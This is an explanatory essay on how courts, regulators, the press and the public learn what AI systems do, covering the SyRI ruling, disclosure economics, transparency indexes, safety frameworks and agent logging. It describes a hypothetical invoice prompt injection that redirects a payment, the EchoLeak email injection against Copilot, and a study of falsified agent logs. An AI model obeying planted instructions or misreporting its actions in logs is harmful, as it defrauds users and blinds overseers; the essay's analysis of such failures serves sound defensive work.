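# How courts, legislatures, professions, the press and the public learn what AI systems do

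## Who asks what AI systems do, and what must they find out?

Accountability for artificial intelligence (AI) means that the organisations that build AI systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) have to explain what the systems did and answer for it. A company or public body can be both. These organisations answer to judges, members of parliament, medical boards, newspapers and people refused a loan, among others. Hardly any of these people and bodies can examine a system themselves, so they rely on what companies publish, automatic logs, data opened to researchers, audits and tests, incident reports, evidence in lawsuits, public records and sometimes leaks.

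Much of the vocabulary for this comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who was writing about the European Union. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) complained that people used "accountability" for almost any kind of good government. He narrowed it to a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may suffer or enjoy consequences.

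The relationship usually runs through three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and what resulted, with reasons if something went wrong. The forum then asks whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Finally, the forum passes judgement, which can bring a fine, a resignation or just bad publicity. Bovens holds that consequences must be possible, though they need not follow, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. On this definition, posting a description of an AI system online does not by itself make a company accountable, because somebody must also be in a position to question the company.

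Bovens distinguished five kinds of forum and counted the media as an informal part of the political one. Later work on algorithms often treats the media separately, since reporters can question an actor directly and also prompt a parliament or regulator to do so.

| Forum | Who belongs to it | What it judges by |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Elected representatives, parties, voters | Policy and its results |
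| Legal | Civil, administrative and criminal courts | Statutes and precedent |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen, supervisory authorities | Legality, proper spending, efficiency |
| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | The profession's own code |
| Social | Interest groups, charities, clients | Effects on the people they speak for |
| Media | Press and broadcasters | Public interest, without formal powers |

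An actor may face several of these forums at once, each wanting different information, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Forums, in turn, face the problem of many hands, because outsiders struggle to work out who inside an organisation contributed what. With AI, the contributors may include a software firm, the agency that bought its product and the official who acted on the output. *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (Wieringa, 2020) reviews 242 articles on algorithms and accountability and sorts them using Bovens's scheme: who the actor is, who the forum is, how the two are related, what the account must contain and what consequences may follow.

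### Why the information stage limits the rest

Busuioc (2020) calls information the "lifeblood of accountability" in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in public administration. A lack of information at the start weakens every later stage of accountability. If a welfare office cannot say which facts raised a claimant's risk score, the claimant cannot argue that those facts are wrong. The office then loses a warning that its system is making mistakes, and a court or ombudsman has no identified failure to correct.

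Outsiders can sometimes learn what a system does without seeing its code. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores American defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and its maker keeps the code secret. Journalists at ProPublica compared people's scores with what they went on to do, and reported that the program was biased against Black defendants. They found a pattern in the results without seeing how the program produced any one score.

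Besides learning how a program reaches its output, a forum has to find out what people do with it. In most of the public-sector uses that Busuioc considers, an official makes the decision after seeing the program's output. Busuioc cites an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which lay participants predicted defendants' risk with an algorithm's advice. They followed the advice selectively, which raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Judges may behave differently from volunteers, but the experiment gives a reason to check how they use a score.

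### Opacity, observability and measurability

In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity, or the lack of sight into a system: organisations keep secrets, most people cannot read code, and machine-learning systems reason in a way that does not match human reasoning. A statute or court order can end secrecy, though trade-secret claims often stand in the way, and a hired expert can read code. Neither remedy does much about the mismatch in reasoning. Rieder and Hofmann (2020), in *Towards platform observability*, illustrate this mismatch with a spam filter that learns from emails users have labelled. Every word in a message slightly affects the verdict, so there may be no single reason why one message landed in the spam folder.

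How often deployers have to accept this last kind of opacity is disputed. Busuioc cites research in which simple models with two or three inputs predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137, and concludes that public bodies should prefer models people can understand. That result concerns one prediction task, and Busuioc grants that deep neural networks, the hardest kind to understand, were still the most successful approach overall. Programs that explain another program's output are a weaker substitute for understandable models, because they approximate the original program and may rely on different variables.

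In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that openness is not enough, and that people too readily equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Disclosure has to make something visible, somebody has to understand what they see, and that understanding has to support a judgement. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a regulator might receive the full code of a neural network and still not know why it turned someone down.

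Rieder and Hofmann take up the objection and propose aiming instead for observability, meaning how far outsiders can work out a system's behaviour from what they can see of it. They focus on online platforms, where "the algorithm" is hard even to locate. YouTube, for example, used one model to pick hundreds of candidate videos and another to rank them, and both learned from what users did. Placing a single online advert can set off a string of auctions, each with its own data and procedures. These systems keep changing, so a one-off inspection goes out of date. Rieder and Hofmann want continuous access, under legal rules, to data on what platforms do, so that researchers and others can investigate their own questions.

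One of Rieder and Hofmann's examples, unrelated to AI, is that German petrol stations must report their prices in real time to a unit of the Federal Cartel Office, which makes them available to websites and apps. Anyone can follow how prices move without knowing how an oil company sets them. Doing the same for platforms is harder because the data describe people, and Rieder and Hofmann accept that some of it would have to be anonymised, aggregated or made available only to certain groups. The idea has since entered law to some extent, and *Outside the Black Box* traces it in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

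Observers also need something to count. Measurability is how far a quality can be turned into a number that tracks it. Fairness is hard to measure because people use competing standards for it. COMPAS's maker answered ProPublica by appealing to a different standard. Roughly, ProPublica asked how often people who did not reoffend had received a high score, while the maker asked whether a high score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever a person's race.

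A score generally cannot meet both standards, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose 50 people reoffend in one group of 100 and 20 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group high-risk and is right about 30. In the second group it labels 20 and is right about 12. In both groups, the label is correct 60% of the time and the program catches 60% of those who reoffend. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 40%, against 8 of 80 in the second, or 10%. More data will not remove the conflict as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the program makes mistakes. A forum has to decide which number it cares about, and Busuioc objects that computer scientists were debating this after the courts had already begun using the scores.

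### Records from a system and records about it

Most forums examine a system after the event, so they depend on what somebody wrote down or stored. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of record. Records from a system show how it actually ran, and records about a system show how people commissioned, built, tested and approved it. For example, a stored list of the risk scores a system produced is a record from it, while the staff manual, the risk assessment and the test results that persuaded a ministry to buy the system are records about it.

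A program's scores and its test reports are not interchangeable. The scores may show that the program flagged one district far more than the next, but not whether anyone had checked for this beforehand. Even a thorough test report may not show what happened to a particular claimant. The EU's AI Act requires both kinds of record for systems it classes as high-risk.

Keeping records of work also changes the work. An employer with an office-attendance rule may count how often staff tap their cards at the door, which measures presence better than work, and staff who know about the count can adjust their behavior to it. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners and found that some employees resisted record-keeping introduced for accountability. A record can therefore be accurate about what it counts and still mislead a forum that treats it as a record of the whole activity.

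### SyRI: a system that no forum could check

The Dutch government's SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or System Risk Indication) linked official data about residents to pick out people for fraud investigation. It could legally use records of work, tax, debt, benefits, education, health insurance and about ten other matters. From 2015 four municipalities started five SyRI projects between them, all in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods", with high rates of poverty and many people on benefits.

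Administrative forums asked about it first. While the legislation was still in draft, the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on new laws, questioned whether such wide data-linking was proportionate and whether a milder method would do. The authority also wanted the state to inform people whom the system had listed as a risk. The government revised the draft but did not answer the main objection, and the two bodies could only advise. Parliament had their warnings and could have stopped the legislation, but both chambers passed it without debate.

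Around the end of 2016 a coalition of civil society groups and individuals, a social forum in Bovens's terms, filed a freedom-of-information request asking how SyRI worked and how authorities used it. The ministry released some documents but held back audit reports and privacy assessments, which the coalition needed to judge whether the intrusion was justified. The state argued that it had to keep its methods secret to detect fraud. The coalition sued in March 2018 and recruited two well-known writers as fellow plaintiffs, partly to get the case onto television.

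Members of parliament now took up the issue and moved to make SyRI transparent, but the responsible state secretary refused. Some information came from the municipalities. The Eindhoven team reported that it had worked around SyRI for half of its investigation, because of problems with the data, and had done without it for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel, SyRI found nothing that other methods had not already found, and nobody pursued its leads. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not detected a single case of fraud. Kathalijne Buitenweg, a member of parliament, asked the state secretary about the Capelle results and found the answers evasive. Outsiders had learned something about what SyRI produced but almost nothing about how it chose people.

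The Hague District Court (2020) had to decide the narrower question of whether the SyRI legislation, as distinct from the system itself, was compatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. Nobody disputed that the legislation interfered with private life, and the court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The judges still had to decide whether the law struck a fair balance between the two, and for that they needed to know what the system did with people's data.

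The state called SyRI "a simple decision tree" that looked for discrepancies. But it had not published the risk model and its indicators or given them to the court, and according to Human Rights Watch (2020) it refused at the hearing to explain meaningfully how SyRI drew its inferences. The judges noted that the legislation "does not provide information on the functioning of the risk model". The legislation also did not show how anyone had validated the model. The judges therefore could not check the state's description, and residents flagged by SyRI could not check the result. On 5 February 2020 the court held that the legislation violated Article 8.

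Secrecy was the main obstacle here. If SyRI really was a simple decision tree, an outside expert could have understood it by reading it, and Ananny and Crawford's worry about seeing a system without understanding it would hardly have applied. But the legislation also allowed more complex techniques, and without access to the model, outsiders could not tell which the state had used.

The ruling also qualifies Busuioc's argument that missing information weakens judgement. The state had to justify an interference with a right, so what the court could not verify counted against the state. When the burden of justification does not fall on the party whose decision is challenged, missing information can protect that party. Busuioc recounts that Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a sentence in which the judge had referred to a COMPAS score, although neither the judge nor the defendant knew how the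 program had calculated it.

The coalition won the case but did not get the information it had first asked for. According to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups, the Hague court declined to order the state to disclose the risk models from the individual projects or to destroy the data it had collected. The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal, so the case ended with the models still secret.

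## Why would a company tell outsiders what its system does?

The Dutch state kept SyRI's risk models secret even though the secrecy helped it lose a court case. A company deciding what to publish about an AI system usually doesn't have to answer to a judge, and until recently few laws specified what it had to disclose. It may still have a commercial reason to be open, because customers can assume the worst about a product if its maker won't describe it.

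In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that customers' suspicion of silent sellers can lead companies to disclose without any law. If disclosure is free, and customers can check it and expect to see it, every seller except the worst will reveal the quality of its product. Economists call this unravelling.

### How unravelling works

Suppose four companies sell software that transcribes doctors' notes. A hospital that knew how accurate each product was would pay $90 for the best, $80 for the next, $40 for the third and $30 for the worst. Each company knows how accurate its product is, but the hospital does not. If no company publishes its product's accuracy, the hospital will pay the average, $60, for any of them.

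The companies with the $90 and $80 products lose money at that price, so they publish their results. The hospital can now work out that a silent company has one of the two worse products, so it offers their average, $35. The company with the $40 product then gains $5 by publishing too. Only the company with the worst product is still silent, so the hospital can infer what it is selling.

The result depends on conditions that AI companies and their customers often do not meet. The simplest is that disclosure is free. Suppose testing and publishing cost a company $15 per sale. The two best companies still publish, and keep $75 and $65. The third would keep only $25 if it published, compared with $35 if it stayed silent, so it stays silent and the hospital cannot tell the two worst products apart. Disclosure can also reveal useful information to rivals. A company with an excellent product may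 then have the most to lose by describing it, so silence is no longer a sign of poor quality.

Customers also have to be able to check a company's claims. Otherwise the company with the $30 product can claim to be selling the $90 one, and a sensible hospital will ignore every company's claims. Customers also have to notice when a company has published nothing. A hospital that doesn't notice and keeps paying $60 gives the third company $20 more than its product is worth. Someone choosing a chatbot may never look for a safety report, and so won't notice if one is missing.

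Silence is also harder to interpret if the company may not have tested its product, and a law that requires companies to publish their test results can discourage testing. Suppose a product is equally likely to be worth $90 or $30, and sells for $60 untested. If the company must publish whatever it finds, it will sell the tested product for $90 half the time and $30 the other half, which averages $60. The company gains nothing by testing and has to pay for the test. A law that requires publication therefore needs to require testing as well.

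Even when disclosure is free and checkable, a company may stay silent if its customers want different things. A bank may want a chatbot that refuses doubtful requests, while a novelist may find the same refusals annoying. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes how a company that is unsure what its audience prefers may say nothing. The economists Hotz and Xiao add that better-informed customers may compare products more closely and force prices down, so good and bad sellers alike can earn more when customers know less.

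Unravelling may never start when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. The hospital pays for accurate notes and may not care how much water a data centre used or whether authors agreed to the use of their books in training, in which case it does not lower its offer when a company leaves these things out. A company also does better to keep quiet about a fault if admitting it could bring a lawsuit that costs more than the sales lost to customers' suspicion.

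### Rewarding what outsiders can count

Outsiders can try to reward disclosure by ranking companies on it or buying from those that disclose more. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described a difficulty with such rewards in a 1991 paper, *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They considered an employee who divides time between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure.

Suppose an employee divides their time between two tasks, and the employer measures only one. In the simplest version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. If the employer pays a bonus in proportion to measured results, the employee spends every working hour on the measured task, however small the bonus is. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and conclude that a fixed salary can be better when the unmeasured task matters enough.

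If customers judge a developer by its published test scores, it may move staff to those tests and away from other work, such as investigating complaints. This assumes that the two tasks compete for staff time. If preparing a public report makes a company keep better records, its staff may also investigate complaints better.

### What AI companies disclose

The most systematic evidence on company disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model on which companies build many products. The index gives a developer one point for each of 100 pieces of information, called indicators, that it makes public about its main model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 34 indicators for what goes into a model, such as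 data and computing power; 30 for the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 for its use and effects.

Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Companies that sent a report | Mean score | Highest score |
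|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | None: researchers gathered the information | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 14 of 19 contacted | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 7 of 23 contacted | 41 | 95 |

The mean scores are a poor guide to whether companies have become more secretive. Part of the rise in 2024 came from a change of method that let companies publish new facts in the reports they sent. For the 2025 edition, still the latest in early December 2026, the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored a different set of companies.

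Better evidence comes from facts that companies disclosed in 2024 but withheld in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had disclosed that it trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI had named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power. Neither disclosed this information for its newer model. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and Google published its Gemini 2.5 documents so late that British lawmakers raised the issue.

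Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and what effects that use has. On average, they earned 15% of the points for describing the size and make-up of their data and 25% for information on usage. Ten of the 13 earned no points for disclosing the environmental impact of training. The companies averaged 69% for their rules on acceptable use, which customers need to see anyway.

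Much of this fits the economics. Twelve companies published tests of their models' abilities, which help sell the models, but only four published tests of risks when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits over risks they have reported, and that copyright cases discourage them from describing their data. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask about data and risks and are better able to use the answers. But Amazon, which the researchers put in the same group, scored only 39.

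IBM's openness is harder to explain. It earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, and Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have a good deal of choice about what they disclose. That seems right, but disclosure may hurt some companies more than others. IBM said its model cost about $10 million to build, so the details of how it was built are probably worth less to rivals than those of a leading laboratory's best model.

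*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to encourage disclosure as well as measure it, by giving companies points for what researchers can count. Under the original rules, a company could earn a point for describing a language model as capable of "text generation", which tells a reader almost nothing. Wan and colleagues tightened that indicator and gave companies sample answers for the first time. IBM then copied the format of the samples in nearly every answer. This makes its answers easier to compare, and there is no evidence that IBM neglected anything else to write them. But a high score shows that a company answered the researchers' questions, not that its system is safe.

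### System cards and safety frameworks

When a developer releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it added. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on September 3 and revised it six days later. A change log at the top lists the revisions. In one of them, OpenAI expanded on the limits of the tests of alignment (whether the model acts as its developers intend) and warned that finding no failures does not prove the model reliable in other settings.

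Readers can learn a lot from such a card, but the company chooses the tests and decides how to report them. OpenAI reports that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to difficult requests taken partly from real use. Outsiders would need those requests to repeat the comparison. In the 2025 index, only two companies published the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of ability, and only IBM did so for tests of risk. No company said how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a test a model had already seen.

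In a safety framework, a company says in advance which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. It defines three tiers for each danger except manipulation. A model reaches the second tier for loss of control if, among other things, it can reliably evade several methods of detection.

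Outsiders can hold a company to a framework like this if the wording is definite. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it was often vague. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure them. Some also changed their frameworks without logging the changes or giving reasons, which makes it hard to tell a sensible update from a weakened promise. OpenAI's framework is better on this point because it commits the company to publishing material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days.

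### The Midas Project's complaint

California has made some of these promises binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what the companies say.

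In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times that year. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, all of which came out after the framework. The Midas Project objected most to the lack of a loss-of-control assessment.

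OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had put Astra in that policy's highest category for cyber risk. The company called the older policy the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. The Midas Project answered that the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control.

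The framework's text partly supports each side. In it, OpenAI says that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a report and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch. It does not expressly promise to publish the tiers, and it has not defined any for manipulation. But it also says that it currently estimates how likely and how severe loss-of-control harms would be. Astra's system card has a related section on alignment, but a reader who finds no loss-of-control assessment cannot tell whether OpenAI kept one private or never made one.

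The Midas Project found this gap by comparing public documents, without access to the models or to anyone inside the company. That would have been much harder before OpenAI wrote its commitments down. The law still lets the company decide what to commit to. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told *Fortune*. This gives a company that must keep its commitments a reason to word them vaguely. The Midas Project had already complained in February that OpenAI released another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI rejected that reading of the framework but, according to *Fortune* (2026), conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

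### The case against disclosing more

Companies say that some information would help attackers. Google told the index's researchers that details of its training data could help people poison it by planting material that corrupts the model. It also said that exact figures for computing power, combined with other facts, could help someone reverse-engineer its methods. Wan and colleagues reply that eight of the 13 companies, including Google, described how they protect their models from theft, and that sharing this much detail does little or no harm to security. That is a good reply for general descriptions of safeguards, but it does not show that a company could safely publish, for example, the exact prompts that made a model write a working cyberattack. A regulator or a vetted examiner could see such material in private, though the public would then have to rely on their word.

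Imitation is a harder objection to answer, because companies spend heavily on methods that a rival could copy from a good enough description. Anthropic gave competitive advantage and intellectual property as its reason for withholding information on 27 of the 100 indicators. IBM's score shows that a company can publish nearly everything and stay in business, but IBM may have had less to protect. Still, much of what outsiders want to know would not help a rival copy the system. Anthropic itself has published an analysis of a million conversations with its chatbot Claude, which showed what people used it for without revealing how to build it.

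Small companies also have fewer people to write reports, and one company declined to take part in the 2025 index because its team was too busy. Yet Writer and AI21 Labs, both startups, scored 72 and 66, well above Google and Amazon. But both chose to take part, and a legal duty would also apply to companies that would rather spend the time on something else. SB 53 deals with this by applying its framework duty only to the largest developers. Where lawmakers draw that line affects competition, because a rule that costs a large company little may be a serious expense for a smaller rival. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. That may well be its reason, but its support is weak evidence that smaller developers could afford the same rules.

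## What do logs record, and can they be trusted?

The Midas Project could check OpenAI's framework against its system cards because both were public, but those documents would not show what a model did for a particular customer on a particular day. To find that out, an investigator needs a log, a time-stamped record that software automatically makes of what a system received, did and returned.

Logs matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank's payment service. An agent may take dozens of steps that nobody watches, whereas someone using a chatbot at least reads its answers.

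### One payment, entry by entry

Suppose a property company uses an agent to pay repair bills, and a clerk asks it to pay a plumber's invoice for $480. A fraudster has tampered with the invoice, adding a line in white text that tells any software reading it to use a different bank account. The agent sends the money to the fraudster. A good log might contain these entries:

| Time | What the log records | What an investigator can ask |
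|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The version of the model and of the software around it | Did other agents run on the same version, and can we rerun the task? |
| 09:14:02 | The company's standing instructions: pay only for approved repairs | Did the instructions cover a change of bank account? |
| 09:14:03 | The clerk's request to pay invoice 311 | Did anyone ask for this payment? |
| 09:14:05 | A tool call (a request to another program) that opens the invoice, and the text it returned | Did outside material mislead the agent? |
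| 09:14:09 | The model's written reasoning, which treats the hidden line as a correction from the plumber | Did the agent miss the change, or notice it and misjudge it? |
| 09:14:11 | An approval screen with the plumber's name and the amount, but no account number | What could the clerk see? |
| 09:14:12 | The clerk's approval | Who approved the payment, and after how long? |
| 09:14:13 | A tool call that pays the fraudster's account, and the bank's reply | What did the agent do? |
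| 09:14:15 | A closing message reporting that the plumber has the money | What did the company believe afterwards? |

The timestamps show that the clerk approved the payment one second after the screen appeared, which suggests a careless check. But even a careful check would not have caught the fraud, because the screen did not show the account number.

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation to sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume that it thinks like a person.

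The fraud had three causes. The company's software did not filter hidden text out of invoices, somebody had planted an instruction in one, and the model mistook the instruction for a correction. If the company had only the bank's record of the payment, it could not tell these causes apart, and it might discipline the clerk instead of adding a filter.

Ezell and colleagues explain which causes each kind of log entry can help to test. The user's request and outside material mainly provide evidence about context, while the model's reasoning and actions provide evidence about all three groups of causes. The researchers caution that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so an investigator should check it against what the agent did.

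The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, shows the limits of what outsiders can learn without a log. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot's software had not caught the email, but they could not tell whether the model had failed to recognise the instructions as hostile or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. This makes it hard to judge whether the fix was adequate.

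Investigators may need other records even when a log is complete. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a list of changes to each model version and the settings needed to rerun a task. When several agents share a task, each may log only its own part, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the whole decision.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

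The AI Act will require logging in high-risk systems. These include AI used for certain sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that pays plumbers would probably fall outside both categories.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, help the provider (roughly, the developer) to monitor it after sale, and help the deployer to monitor it in use (Future of Life Institute, *Article 12*).

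The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify a session log for agents. For security-critical actions, a more specific standard from OWASP, a software-security organisation, calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome.

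Providers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). The duty covers only logs under the firm's control, and a firm that uses a supplier's online service may hold few of them. *Right to History* (2026) points out that when people run agents on their own computers, there may be no provider that holds a log.

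National authorities can require a provider to give them access to its logs but must treat what they learn as confidential, according to the summary of Article 21 in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). None of these articles gives a rejected job applicant or a journalist a right to see the logs.

The main start date was 2 August 2026, but standards and national authorities were not ready. An amendment adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex moved it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. It also clarified that a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Some high-risk systems may therefore lack the required logs well after 2028.

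Car logs are more clearly defined. Most new cars carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of measurements when a crash triggers it. US rules list what it must capture, including speed, braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. It would be hard to write such a short list for agents, which do far more varied things. An agent's mistake also doesn't trigger a recording the way a crash does. The property company might hear about the missing money only when the plumber complains weeks later, so it has to keep the full log until then.

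Crash investigators can compare the recorder's data with skid marks and damage to the car. Under a 2015 US law, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, who can let an investigator read them. An AI agent's log usually belongs to a company whose conduct may be in question.

### Detecting later changes

A company that holds its own log could edit it after an incident. One common defence is to chain the entries together with hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and its own hash is calculated from both that stored hash and the entry's contents.

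Here are three entries from the payment log, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Previous entry's hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens invoice 311 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Screen shows name and amount | 7c1e | b92a |
| 3 | Clerk approves | b92a | 05d4 |

Suppose the company later edits entry 2 to say that the screen also showed the account number, which would shift the blame to the clerk. Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash will get a different value, say e613. Entry 3 still holds the original hash, b92a, so the mismatch reveals the edit. The company could replace b92a with e613 in entry 3, but that would change entry 3's hash from 05d4.

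Someone with enough access could recalculate every hash from entry 2 onwards and produce a new chain that passes the check. The change can be detected only if an outsider has kept the original final hash, 05d4. The outsider doesn't need to see the rest of the log. To make such changes detectable, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, lets operators store the latest hash in an outside medium that accepts additions but not edits. Without such a step, people still have to trust the operator, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026).

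### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain cannot show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the software records an approval that nobody gave, it calculates the hash from the false entry and every later check passes. The July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, included falsified transcripts.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on aider, a coding agent. They altered its harness, the software that runs the model, calls tools for it and writes the log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed the check all 28 times.

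A harness can also lose material when nobody has tampered with it. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 had logs with calls missing for this or a similar reason. Such gaps were less common overall. Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading logs among 365 they had not altered, nearly all from SWE-agent.

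Logs made faults much easier to find. Three AI models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the log, and in at most 17% when they had only the finished code. But readers were poor at spotting altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed 115 logs in one place each. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% of the changes, and two of the models detected 49%. The third detected 85% but also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched logs.

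Comparing the log with a second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. The experiment used short coding tasks, and the researchers controlled the second record, whereas a company that controls both records could falsify both. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the framework's own software.

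Ordinary business systems can sometimes supply the second record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The mail server's record doesn't show which of these happened, but without it nobody checking the log would know about the fourth email. In the property company's case, the bank's statement would show which account received the money, whatever the agent's log contained.

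### What record-keeping costs

Logging takes storage and staff time and affects how people work. Chappidi and colleagues use "accountability capture" to describe how organisations rearrange their work to produce records for accountability, and the further effects this has. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who wrote in 1993 about employers reorganising work so that computers could track it.

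For their survey, they screened people with software experience on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. They stopped when 100 people who worked with or managed algorithmic systems had completed it. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
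| It keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |

Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 called it positive, and some said that staff had become more careful. But one respondent wrote of an "Orwellian feeling", and another described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. An auditor who looked only at the data on the day would have been fooled, but a log of every edit might have exposed the changes.

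The survey is a rough guide, since each person answered for a whole organisation and the questions covered algorithmic systems in general. Nearly half of the organisations surveyed also used the records to monitor their staff, which may be one reason for the resistance. The log entry showing the clerk's one-second approval would interest a fraud investigator, but a manager could also use it to discipline the clerk.

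Privacy is a more basic objection. The payment log contains the plumber's bank details, and the log of an agent that reads a company's email may include messages from people who don't know the agent exists. Data protection law generally requires organisations to collect only what they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. Saving everything in case of an incident is hard to reconcile with either rule.

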